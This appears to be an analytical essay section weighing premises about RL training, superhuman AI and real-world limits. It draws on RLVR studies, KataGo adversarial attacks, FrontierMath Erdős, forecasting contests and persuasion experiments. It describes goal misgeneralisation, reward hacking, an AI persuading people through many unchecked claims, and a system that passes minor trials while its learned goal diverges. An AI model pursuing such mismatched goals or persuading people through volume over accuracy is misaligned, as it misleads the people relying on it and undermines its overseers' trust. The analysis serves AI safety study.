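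Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022) that a single number is a poor basis for general ability. An agent that receives separate scores for speed and safety, for example, can learn about each and adapt quickly when their relative importance changes, while an agent that has only received their sum may have to learn again. Vamplew and colleagues accept that reward can drive learning but dispute that all of it should be combined into one number.

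*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel et al., 2021) proves that some tasks can't be captured by any reward that depends only on the current situation and action. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid. If going left everywhere and going right everywhere both earn the maximum, then so does going left from some squares and right from others, which breaks the rule. Letting the agent remember its first move solves the problem, so the proof doesn't rule out training on such tasks. It still limits the thesis, because a task that anyone can state in a sentence may have no reward of this standard form until someone also changes what the agent can observe or remember.

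## Where training falls short of a well-specified objective

According to premises 1 and 2, training can raise a system's score on a checkable objective, and the rise does not stop at the human level. Both premises need qualifying, even when the objective matches its purpose perfectly. On some objectives, training never makes any initial progress. On others, it produces a system that outscores people on average but fails badly in unusual situations, or one that has learned to pursue something other than the objective.

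### Checking a solution and finding one

Finding a secret encryption key is about as precisely specified as an objective can be. AES-128, a version of the most widely used shared-key cipher, has a 128-bit key. An attacker who has a message in both plain and encrypted form can test a candidate key almost instantly by encrypting the plain message with it and checking whether the result matches the encrypted one. But there are 2^128 possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A machine that tested a billion billion keys every second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all.

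Training can't shorten the search by learning from near misses, because the check doesn't show which wrong keys are close. A key with 127 correct digits produces text as garbled as a random key does. The task has the first four of Wei's properties but lacks the fifth, a continuous reward.

Cases like this explain why Wei restricts his law to tasks that are "possible to solve". Some checkable objectives, such as proving a false statement, have no solution, and others may have solutions that nobody knows how to find. For each task in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* collection of open problems, mathematicians wrote a program that can check a proposed answer, although nobody knew a correct one.

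Computer scientists have formalized the gap between checking a solution and finding one. The class P contains the problems a computer can solve efficiently, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The class NP contains the problems for which a computer can efficiently check a proposed solution. Most researchers believe that some problems in NP are not in P, which would mean that their solutions are easier to check than to find, but nobody has proved it.

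A stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting variables to true or false so that they meet a set of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every combination of n variables takes 2^n steps, and the hypothesis is that every method needs time that grows exponentially with n. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the hypothesis. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, the proof had passed a check in Lean, and two of the hypothesis's originators were to join an outside review. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* reports that Anthropic also claimed a disproof. The headline of *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) indicates that the experts had not yet decided on 7 November.

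Even a correct disproof would leave most of the gap. OpenAI claims a method that runs in subexponential time, which is still slower than the polynomial time that P requires. For example, 2^√n is subexponential, but with 16,384 variables it comes to 2^128 steps, as many as there are AES-128 keys.

AI may still narrow the gap by finding better methods rather than guessing solutions. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two improved attacks that the company's researchers found using Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other speeds up an existing line of attack on AES-128, but only on a version with seven rounds of scrambling instead of the full ten (eSecurity Planet, *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*, 2026). Neither attack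 affects systems in use. The key search is therefore out of reach under known methods, but nobody has proved that no better method exists.

Some critics go further and deny that checking work is generally easier than producing it. Writing a program that halts is easy, since a blank one will do, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it halts.

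Someone who orders a program that halts doesn't need to be able to recognise every such program. They can reject any program whose behaviour they can't follow, or ask for a proof that it halts, which is easy to check. Similarly, it is hard to recover two large primes from their product, but whoever multiplied them can supply the primes, and it is easy to check them by multiplying them again.

That reply works less well when the producer is trying to fool the checker, or when training selects for whatever passes the check. A programmer who finds a security hole in some code can demonstrate it, and the demonstration is usually easy to check. But no single demonstration can establish that the code has no holes, because that claim covers every possible attack. Premise 1 is therefore best supported for objectives where a successful attempt can include evidence that it succeeded.

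Producing that evidence can be harder than solving the problem. An OpenAI model wrote an 18-page proof that settled a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because it had to derive a deep result that the paper could cite. The formal evidence may also support a different argument from the one people read. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a study led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid motion, did not match the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI thinks its models may have found two.

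### When no attempt succeeds

Even when a solution is within reach of known methods, a system learning by trial has to stumble on it before training can reinforce it. Suppose a language model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and training compares its answers in groups of 64. The chance that a group contains at least one success is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^64 ≈ 0.0064,

or about 0.6%. In the other 99.4% of groups every answer scores zero and the model learns nothing. On average it takes about 156 groups to produce one success. That success then has a very large effect, with an advantage of +7.9 under the GRPO formula, but the developers have paid for 10,000 attempts to get it.

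Success is often this unlikely on long tasks. If a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right 40% of the time, it completes the whole task in about one attempt in 10,000. Longer attempts also cost more. A post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research gives a rough guess of $0.10 to $1 for each long attempt at a hard software task. At those prices, one success would cost about $1,000 to $10,000.

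Developers have three main ways to address this problem. One is to start with easier tasks, for example by giving the model the first seven of the ten steps and asking for the rest. The model then succeeds in 6.4% of attempts, and more than 98% of groups contain a success. As the model improves, the developers reveal fewer steps. This works only if the model learns something from the easier tasks that it needs for the hard one.

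The second way is to give partial credit. If developers reward each completed step, the model can learn from attempts that fail at the end. But this changes the objective, so a chess program that earns points for captures may take a queen and lose the game. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that one form of partial credit avoids this problem. In its simplest version, the developers add reward for each gain on some measure of progress, subtract the same amount for each equal loss, and subtract the net total at the end. The extra rewards cancel over a whole game, so the best policy stays the same, but the program gets earlier feedback on its progress.

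The third way is to start from a stronger model, usually one that has learned from more or better human writing. If the starting model gets each of the ten steps right 60% of the time instead of 40%, it completes the task in 0.6% of attempts, and about a third of the groups contain a success. A moderate improvement in the starting model can therefore allow training to make steady progress on a task where it previously made almost none. For the same reason, if one generation of models fails to learn a task, that is only weak evidence that the next will fail too.

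None of this helps with the encryption key, because nobody knows a useful measure of partial progress, and practice at guessing short keys does not make long ones guessable. Self-play in Go and chess avoids this problem almost entirely, because a game between equal players usually has a winner even when both play badly.

### New ability or more reliable ability

RLVR depends on the model sometimes succeeding, so it is unclear whether it teaches a language model to solve problems it could not solve before or only makes it more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. Yue and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing models before and after RLVR on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning.

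Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the model has probability p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving that problem at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Pass@1 shows how reliable the model is, while pass@k with a large k gives an idea of which problems it can solve at all.

The trained models did better when k was small, but the original, or base, models did better when k was large. To see how this can happen, suppose the base model has a 30% chance of solving each problem in one half of a test on any given attempt, and a 1% chance for each problem in the other half. Training raises the first rate to 90%, but the model also stops trying the unusual approaches that the other half requires, so its success rate there falls to zero.

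| Attempts per problem (k) | Solved by the base model | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.5% | 45% |
| 4 | 40% | 50% |
| 16 | 57% | 50% |
| 256 | 96% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues also found that the base models could already generate the reasoning in the trained models' answers. They concluded that RLVR models' abilities come from the base model and are "bounded by" it. Distillation, in which a model learns from the answers of a stronger one, could add new patterns of reasoning. This can help weaker models catch up, but the developers of the most capable model have no stronger model to learn from.

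One reply is that large-k scores overstate what the base model can do on some problems, because with hundreds of attempts a model can reach the right answer by luck or through faulty reasoning. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, as in some well-known mathematics contests, random guessing has a 64% chance of hitting it within 1,024 attempts. This reply is weaker for coding, where randomly generated code almost never passes a good set of tests, and Yue and colleagues found the same pattern there.

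Other replies attribute the bound to the training that Yue and colleagues examined. A team at Nvidia reported in 2025 that when RLVR ran for much longer and on more varied tasks, models solved some problems that their base models had failed in every attempt. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that planning the order or difficulty of training tasks can take a model beyond its base. If these replies are right, the bound applies only to particular training recipes. That would make sense, because a model gets no signal from problems it never solves, but a well-chosen sequence of tasks lets it use each new skill to learn the next.

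The word "bounded" also needs qualifying. A language model normally gives every possible text at least a tiny probability, so strictly speaking its range already includes every proof and every encryption key. The claim is meaningful only for a number of attempts that someone could realistically make. Training that raises the chance of a correct proof from one in a trillion to one in ten has in practice added an ability, even if the base model could in theory have produced the proof.

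Premise 2 depends less on whether RLVR creates abilities than on what the base model can already do. A model trained on the writing of millions of people may occasionally combine methods in a way no single person would, and making those combinations routine could be enough to surpass people. But if Yue and colleagues are right about current methods, progress would depend heavily on better base models, and more RLVR on the same base would bring diminishing gains.

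### The gap between a trained system and its objective

Training may greatly improve a system and still leave it short of the best possible score. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) use the term "Objective Satisfaction Assumption" for the common belief that a trained model optimises the objective its developers set. They argue that this assumption fails in all realistic conditions, however well people specify the objective, and use a standard result from learning theory to explain the shortfall.

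Let L be a system's average loss in actual use, where a lower loss is better. Then

L(trained system) − L(ideal system) = optimisation error + estimation error + approximation error.

Approximation error is the difference between the ideal system and the best network of a given size, which can't represent every possible rule. Estimation error arises because the system learns from a limited sample of situations, so the network that does best on the sample usually isn't the one that does best in use. Optimisation error arises because training stops before finding the network that does best on the sample.

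Suppose an ideal system would make mistakes in 1% of cases, the best network of the chosen size in 3%, the network that best fits the training data in 6%, and the system that training actually produces in 7%. The trained system's error rate is then 6 percentage points above the ideal. Two of those points are approximation error, which larger networks reduce. Three are estimation error, which more varied data reduces, and one is optimisation error, which longer training reduces.

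Optimisation error can be negative, although Maier and colleagues state that none of the three terms can. If training had stopped early and left the system with mistakes in 5% of cases, that term would be −1 point, because the network that best fits the training data would make more mistakes in use. Developers often stop training early for this reason. The correction doesn't affect the main conclusion, since the total can't fall below zero and will rarely be exactly zero for a complex task.

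However, a system can miss the optimum and still do far better than people. AlphaZero, for example, did not play perfect chess, but it played better than any human. The three errors are therefore evidence against the idea that training produces a perfect optimiser, but not against premise 2.

Estimation error can change what a system pursues as well as how well it performs. Maier and colleagues mention an image classifier that learned to recognise insects from natural photographs, in which the insects usually sat on leaves. The classifier came to associate foliage with insects and could fail when an insect appeared on an unusual background. Many rules would have scored well on the training photographs, and the score did not distinguish the intended rule from the one about leaves.

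When a system acts instead of classifying, a mistake of this sort can lead it to pursue the wrong goal skilfully. Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind described this in 2022 as goal misgeneralisation. The system remains capable in a new situation, but it pursues a goal that only happened to match the intended one during training. In one example, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order and trained alongside an expert that always took the correct route. The agent learned to follow its partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that took a wrong route, the agent followed it too and kept receiving penalties.

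The score for visiting the spheres was correct throughout and fell when the agent went wrong, so this was not reward hacking. The agent also moved through its surroundings well, so incompetence does not explain the failure. Its developers could have written a flawless objective and still ended up with an agent that pursued something else.

The objection weakens the capability claim, because a system that has learned the wrong rule may lose its advantage when conditions change. But it also makes a faithful objective less reassuring. Even if premise 4 were false and people could write down everything they wanted, developers would still need evidence that the trained system pursued what they had written, and good scores in training would not supply it. Broader training data would have broken the link between the expert and the correct route, but developers can only do this for links they have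 thought of.

A deployed system can also change the conditions it learned from. Maier and colleagues give the example of a recommendation system whose suggestions gradually alter its users' behaviour, so that the data it learned from no longer describe them. They leave this effect out of their main argument because they consider the research on it too preliminary.

### Superhuman on average

The Go program KataGo is the best-known example of a system that plays far better than the best professionals in almost every game but still has a serious weakness. In 2022 researchers began training opponents solely to beat it, and these opponents won most of their games against it. They were not good at Go in general, since human amateurs could beat them. The most successful ones led KataGo into positions where it did not detect, until too late, that a large ring of its own stones was about to be captured.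 A strong amateur learned the method and used it to beat KataGo without a computer's help.

Self-play helps to explain the weakness. A program that practises against itself sees the positions that strong play produces, but hardly any that arise when an opponent deliberately plays strangely. Its average score against normal opponents barely reflects how well it plays in those positions. This is estimation error again, but here an adversary searches for the positions where the error is largest.

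Researchers have tried including such games in training, training an attacker and a defender against each other in repeated rounds, and building a program on a different type of network. Some of these defences worked against known attacks, but by 2024 newly trained attackers had beaten each of the defended programs. Robustness has therefore proved much harder to achieve than average strength, even in a game with fixed rules and an exact score. Much more training might still close the gaps.

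AI performance in mathematics is similarly uneven, but across problems rather than opponents. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra achieved a near-perfect score on FrontierMath Tier 4, whose problems have known answers. The same month, Epoch AI published FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 problems that nobody had solved. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of the problems Erdős posed, picked them from 652 open ones for their interest and difficulty. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, with one attempt, a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

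Epoch AI reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems and four other models solved none. In further attempts, often with larger budgets, Astra brought its total to five. It solved one problem in all six attempts, another in all four, and two others only once in three attempts. It made another 172 attempts at the remaining problems and solved none. The successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each, but all the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem solved.

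These results resemble the pattern expected when success is rare. A few problems were well within the model's range, a few were at its edge, and the model showed no sign of progress on most. Epoch's test also requires the model to write the whole proof in Lean within the same budget, so a model might find a correct argument but run out of budget before formalising it.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from a collection of 722 manuscripts that OpenAI published on 6 October. A different, unreleased model had produced the manuscripts without Epoch's budget limit, so the two results don't measure how fast a single system improved. But they do show that failing at $300 per problem was poor evidence that a problem was beyond AI.

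OpenAI's figures also imply a failure rate, though the company did not present them that way. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems and that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results. If each family settles about one of those problems, the model succeeded on roughly 9%. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after experts found a significant error. Andrew Sutherland of MIT has asked the company to also publish the problems the model failed to solve.

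His request bears on premise 2. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, point out that announced successes on open problems are not a systematic study of what AI can do. Such successes prove that a system can surpass every mathematician on some problems, but measuring how often it does so requires a list of all its attempts. A 9% success rate on problems that had defeated mathematicians is extraordinary, but it is far from solving every problem that can be stated in Lean.

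### The two premises restated

Premise 1 holds under certain conditions on the task and the system's starting point. Training can raise a system's average score on a checkable objective when a solution exists, a feasible method leads to it, and the system already succeeds occasionally or can learn to through easier tasks, partial credit or a better starting model.

Premise 2 still holds as a claim about average performance. Where those conditions hold, nothing in the training method stops improvement at the human level, and in several fields AI systems have improved well beyond it. But the resulting system need not be optimal. It may lose to a weak opponent who knows how to exploit its flaws, and it may have learned a goal that matches the objective only in the situations it trained on.

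## Limits set by the real world

Epic, an American maker of hospital software, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis, so part of its apparent accuracy came from diagnoses doctors had already made. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give this example in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025).

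According to premise 3, an advantage in training carries over to the real world. Epic's tool never had the advantage that its test scores suggested, and better testing would have shown this. Other obstacles remain even when a system really does outperform people at the task it practised.

### Why practice is harder outside a computer

Wei argues that digital progress is faster than physical progress because iteration is faster. He gives the example of a novel diet. Suppose each trial takes five years. With enough money and volunteers, researchers could test 1,000 diets at once, but that would still be only one round. Under the simplified assumptions used earlier for repeated selection, 1,000 attempts gain about 25 standard deviations when split into ten rounds of 100, but only about 6 when split into two rounds of 500. Ten rounds of diet trials would take 50 years, whereas AlphaGo Zero played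 about 19 games a second.

Some attempts also can't be undone, such as a test drive in which a self-driving car hits a pedestrian. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that developers of self-driving cars used a loop much like AlphaZero's. Better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, and the data from those drives improved the software. But the process took more than two decades, compared with a few hours for AlphaZero, because safety limited how far developers could scale up each round.

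Real-world testing takes longer when failures are rare. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles. A company would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its self-driving cars are no more dangerous. If it then changes the software substantially, some of that evidence no longer applies.

Chance imposes a different kind of limit. Weather forecasts become random about 15 days ahead because the atmosphere is chaotic, so tiny errors in the starting measurements grow until they overwhelm the forecast. If errors doubled every two days, measurements a thousand times more accurate would extend the forecast by only about 20 days. The real gain would be smaller because the smallest errors in the atmosphere grow fastest. Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle* quotes the originator of the "butterfly effect" as saying of weather that "precise,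 very-long-range forecasting would seem to be nonexistent", and applies the same reasoning to politics and war, where the same situation can lead to several futures.

People and institutions also take time to change. Nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had barely affected productivity statistics. Narayanan and Kapoor, drawing on work by Paul David, explain that factory owners gained little from electrification until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and reorganised the work. Better motors would not have brought about those changes much sooner.

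### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor include these obstacles in a general account of how AI will affect society. They distinguish three stages: inventing AI methods, developing useful products, and adoption, when people and organisations change how they work. Each stage has its own speed limits, so they expect large economic effects to take decades. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, and they don't mean that it is unimportant.

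They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, so their argument does not depend on AI research stalling. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, their September 2025 follow-up, adds that an AI able to improve its own design would still face external bottlenecks. They acknowledge in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if such self-improvement happens.

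Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that test scores reveal much about professional work. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but the exam emphasises knowledge of the law over practical skills, which are harder to test. Sorting legal requests by subject has clear right answers, whereas lawyers can reasonably disagree about how to draft a filing. They conclude that the easier a task is to measure, the less likely it is to be the complex work that defines a profession. If they are right, training AI on checkable objectives will bring the largest gains in the least important parts of a job.

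An AI system would probably need experiments on people or organisations to discover which drugs or economic policies work. Narayanan and Kapoor think that societies will not, and should not, let AI developers scale up such experiments quickly.

Most of this concerns the speed of change, but the essay also makes a stronger claim about how far AI can go. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that machines dominate chess because people calculate slowly, and that calculation speed matters much less in most other fields. In some of those fields, including forecasting and persuasion, they think trained people are already close to the "irreducible error", the error that remains because the outcome is partly random. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their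 own interests.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, an early reply to the essay, calls its empirical predictions about forecasting and persuasion "now-falsified or soon-to-be falsified". Results from 2026 provide a better test of those predictions.

### Forecasting at the human level

In February 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus announced that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI, and projected that AI could overtake them by mid-2027. On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs took second and fifth place. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that hundreds of entrants answered questions such as how much Brent crude oil would cost and whether American states or EU countries would restrict data centres. Jeffrey Liang built the winning program in under 150 hours for a couple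 of thousand dollars, and it beat entries from four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

The Cup does not settle whether AI now outperforms the best human forecasters. Its human entrants were not necessarily the world's strongest, and its questions covered only four months. The scoring may also have favoured programs, because it gave the most points to forecasters who were closest to the truth for longest, and a program can update its forecasts at any hour. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with Preseen, one of the AI companies that competed, compares such wins to exhibition results rather than stringent head-to-head contests. His caveat carries some weight because his company benefits from publicity about the wins.

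More systematic evidence points to parity. In July the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents had probably caught up with skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, its evolving set of questions, meaning that the difference between them was not statistically detectable. But parity is consistent both with people being near the limit of forecasting accuracy and with AI still improving and just now passing the human level.

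In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, the blogger Scott Alexander estimates a roughly 70% chance that AI will forecast far better than the best people. Daniel Reeves, who argues the opposite, co-wrote a 2010 study of forecasts about sport and box-office takings, which found that prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, beat simple statistical models by only 3% to 6%. Alexander replies that leagues deliberately keep sport unpredictable, for instance by equalising the teams, and that small changes in these error measures can represent large gains in knowledge.

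A standard measure of accuracy shows why both readings are possible. The Brier score is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. If the event's true probability is p and the forecaster says q, the average score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term is the irreducible error, which is 0.21 for an event with a 70% chance. A forecaster who says 60% averages 0.22, so an error of ten percentage points worsens the score by less than 5%. The same error could change a decision about whether to invest. Forecasters can therefore have similar scores, all close to the best possible, even when their judgement differs in ways that matter in practice.

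The limit on forecasting accuracy can also change. Narayanan and Kapoor explain in their guide that irreducible error depends on the available data, so better polls allow better election forecasts. They maintain that forecasting differs from chess because a trained team with fairly simple tools can extract almost everything the data contain. Practice in 2026 counts against that claim, because AI's speed lets it gather more of the relevant facts. The forecaster who works with Preseen reports that an AI can do in half an hour research that would take him a week, including reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

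The comparison also becomes hard to test if the human team is allowed to use the AI. A person who can copy the machine's forecast will do worse than the machine only by overruling it. People would then appear to match the AI even though the machine did most of the forecasting.

AI forecasts have a clear cost advantage, however accurate they become. A forecast from a team of top human forecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the company FutureSearch charges a few dollars for one that takes ten minutes. People can therefore buy many more forecasts, even if there is a limit to how accurate each one can be.

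### Out-persuading champion debaters

The evidence on persuasion is stronger because it comes from controlled experiments that compared AI with people selected for their skill. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people across four preregistered experiments. The researchers, from the University of Oxford, other universities and the UK AI Security Institute, published their plans before collecting the data.

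In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

The human persuaders included people who had qualified through a four-round persuasion tournament and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policy issues, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the second experiment, 43 of them returned after two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The third experiment used professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm.

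| Human persuaders | Change in agreement they produced (points, compared with control) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament-selected members of the public | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's lead over the debaters, measured separately within each experiment, fell from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1 after it, a larger drop than the table shows. But the debaters' improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each persuader's effect separately and found nobody who reliably matched the AI.

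The AI's advantage came largely from writing more. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters. The restriction also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were poor at noticing inaccurate ones.

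A fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with an AI or a professional canvasser. The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with the control group, while the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

These results don't directly test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which is about persuading people to act against their own interests. People lose nothing by changing an opinion in a survey, and Narayanan and Kapoor had dismissed even tests in which people gave up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate voluntarily. But the results undermine their reason for the prediction. If trained people were close to the limit of what persuasion can achieve, an AI could not have beaten champions by several points. The AI won mainly through speed, which they had considered irrelevant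 in most fields. Their guide predates these experiments and the September Cup. In a 2026 interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan restated the argument about bottlenecks, which neither result affects.

A follow-up in September 2026 makes the AI's lead look less important. Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The AI still led by 1.5 points, and a campaign that wants votes next year cares more about that lead than about the one measured right after the chat. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers by text, so people who know and trust the person persuading them may respond differently.

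### More activity than results

Software shows a similar gap between what people measure and the result they want. In research that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%. Software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not increase to match.

A bottleneck could produce the gap between activity and releases. Suppose writing code accounts for 36% of the time needed for a release, and the rest goes on tasks such as deciding what to build and reviewing the code. If AI makes the writing 2.8 times as fast, the time per release falls to

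0.64 + 0.36/2.8 = 0.77

of what it was, and releases rise by about 30%. Even if the writing took no time at all, releases could rise by only 56%. Faster reviewing would lift that limit, but downloads depend on how much new software people want and have time to try. They may also simply lag behind releases, in which case the gap will narrow.

At one firm that had mandated a doubling of pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) per developer, He and colleagues (July 2026) found that the number had reached 2.09 times its earlier level. A result this close to the target is reason to suspect that developers split single changes into two, but a successful policy would produce the same result, and there is no way to tell from the count alone which happened.

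Deciding whether a finding answers the research question is also hard to automate. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 on research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both of the agents' results. A check on one of the two with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave a similar outcome.

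In Anthropic's experiment, by contrast, Claude agents closed 97% of a performance gap using scoring rules that people had supplied. In the open-ended study, a program could check whether code ran, but not whether the work had answered the question well. Two cases are very little evidence, and researchers judging rival answers to their own questions may not be neutral. *At a glance*, the index to Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, lists an August 2026 essay titled "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research". The "yet" is important because the study tested particular models on two questions.

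### Ways to shorten the loop

Developers can avoid some of these obstacles by moving practice onto computers. Forecasting companies give their programs snapshots of old data, ask about events whose outcomes are already known, then adjust the instructions and try again. They can reset the programs and repeat this without limit, and each question takes minutes to resolve instead of months. Hindustan Times points out that no human forecaster can practice this way, because people can't wipe their memories.

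A program can practise forecasting on past events, such as the last election, because a forecast usually doesn't change the event it concerns. Decisions do change events, and old data contains only the consequences of decisions people actually made, so a program can't learn from it what would have happened under a different campaign. Conditional forecasts, such as how a policy would affect crime, have the same problem. The experts Alexander consulted for *The AI Forecasting Agenda* thought AI was still worse than the top human forecasters at such questions.

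Robots can speed up physical experiments without making the checks on the results trustworthy. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* describes a mobile robot that searched on its own for better photocatalysts, materials that use light to drive chemical reactions, by varying ten factors at once. The team behind A-Lab, an automated laboratory, reported making dozens of inorganic compounds, but other scientists later questioned how the lab had identified them.

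Systems already in use can also supply training data. A car company learns from every mile its cars drive, and one car's mistake can improve the whole fleet. Narayanan and Kapoor expect learning from use to be slower in other industries, because organisations guard sensitive data and much of what their workers know is not written down. AI systems would then have to learn separately in each industry, and sometimes in each organisation.

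People face the same obstacles. A nutrition researcher who runs one five-year trial after another will finish about eight in a career. An AI system that learns from the results of thousands of researchers might therefore surpass each of them, even if its feedback came no faster. Slow feedback preserves people's advantage only if machines learn more slowly than people do from the same evidence.

### Delays and ceilings

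Real-world obstacles can delay an AI system's advantage over people or limit its size. Suppose perfect performance scores 100, the best people score 80, and each round of learning halves the system's distance from perfection. Starting from zero, the system scores 50, then 75, then 87.5, passing people in the third round. That happens within three hours if each round takes an hour, and within fifteen years if each takes five years. But if chance makes any score above 80 impossible, the system never passes them.

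Slow feedback, irreversible attempts and institutional change mostly delay AI's progress rather than cap it. Self-driving cars, for example, took two decades to arrive. An institution can also impose a cap, for example by permanently forbidding a use of AI, but the cap lasts only as long as people keep the rule in place. Randomness sets a true cap on performance for a given set of data. Premise 3 may therefore become true only after a delay in many fields, and in a few it may fail however capable the system becomes.

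Delay reduces the danger when people use the time to notice damage and stop it. This addresses Wiener's worry about machines that act too fast for anyone to interrupt. Delay does not remove the danger, though. The case for AI risk outlined in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) includes a route in which AI systems gain power gradually. Slow feedback can also hide damage. A diet that harms people after ten years will look safe in a five-year trial, and a developer who can't wait even five years may train a system on weight loss after six weeks. Slow feedback then holds back progress on health but not on weight loss, the proxy.

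Irreversibility similarly slows learning in the real world, because a system can't freely practice actions that can't be undone. But it also makes mistakes permanent when a system that learned in a simulator or on a computer network acts in the world.

A ceiling on prediction offers real protection against plans that depend on accurate long-range forecasts, but less against a small advantage used many times. A gambler who wins 55% of even-money bets, and stakes a tenth of his current money on each, will typically double his money about every 140 bets. According to Hindustan Times, one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. That was the sixth-best return in the market's history, so luck and selection probably explain some of it, but it shows how quickly gains can compound. Control also doesn't always require prediction. A thermostat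 keeps a room warm by reacting to changes in temperature, without forecasting the weather.

Institutions offer the most direct protection. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations test a system in minor roles before trusting it with major ones, so a robot that broke traffic laws to fetch paperclips faster would be withdrawn long before anyone gave it real power. They expect agents trained to pursue a single objective over long periods in the open-ended real world to be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous". This is plausible for failures that appear early and have an obvious cause. It is less reassuring about a system that behaves well in every minor role because its learned goal matches the intended one in those roles, but might not in major ones. An organisation that judges the trial by a proxy may also promote a system for the wrong reason.

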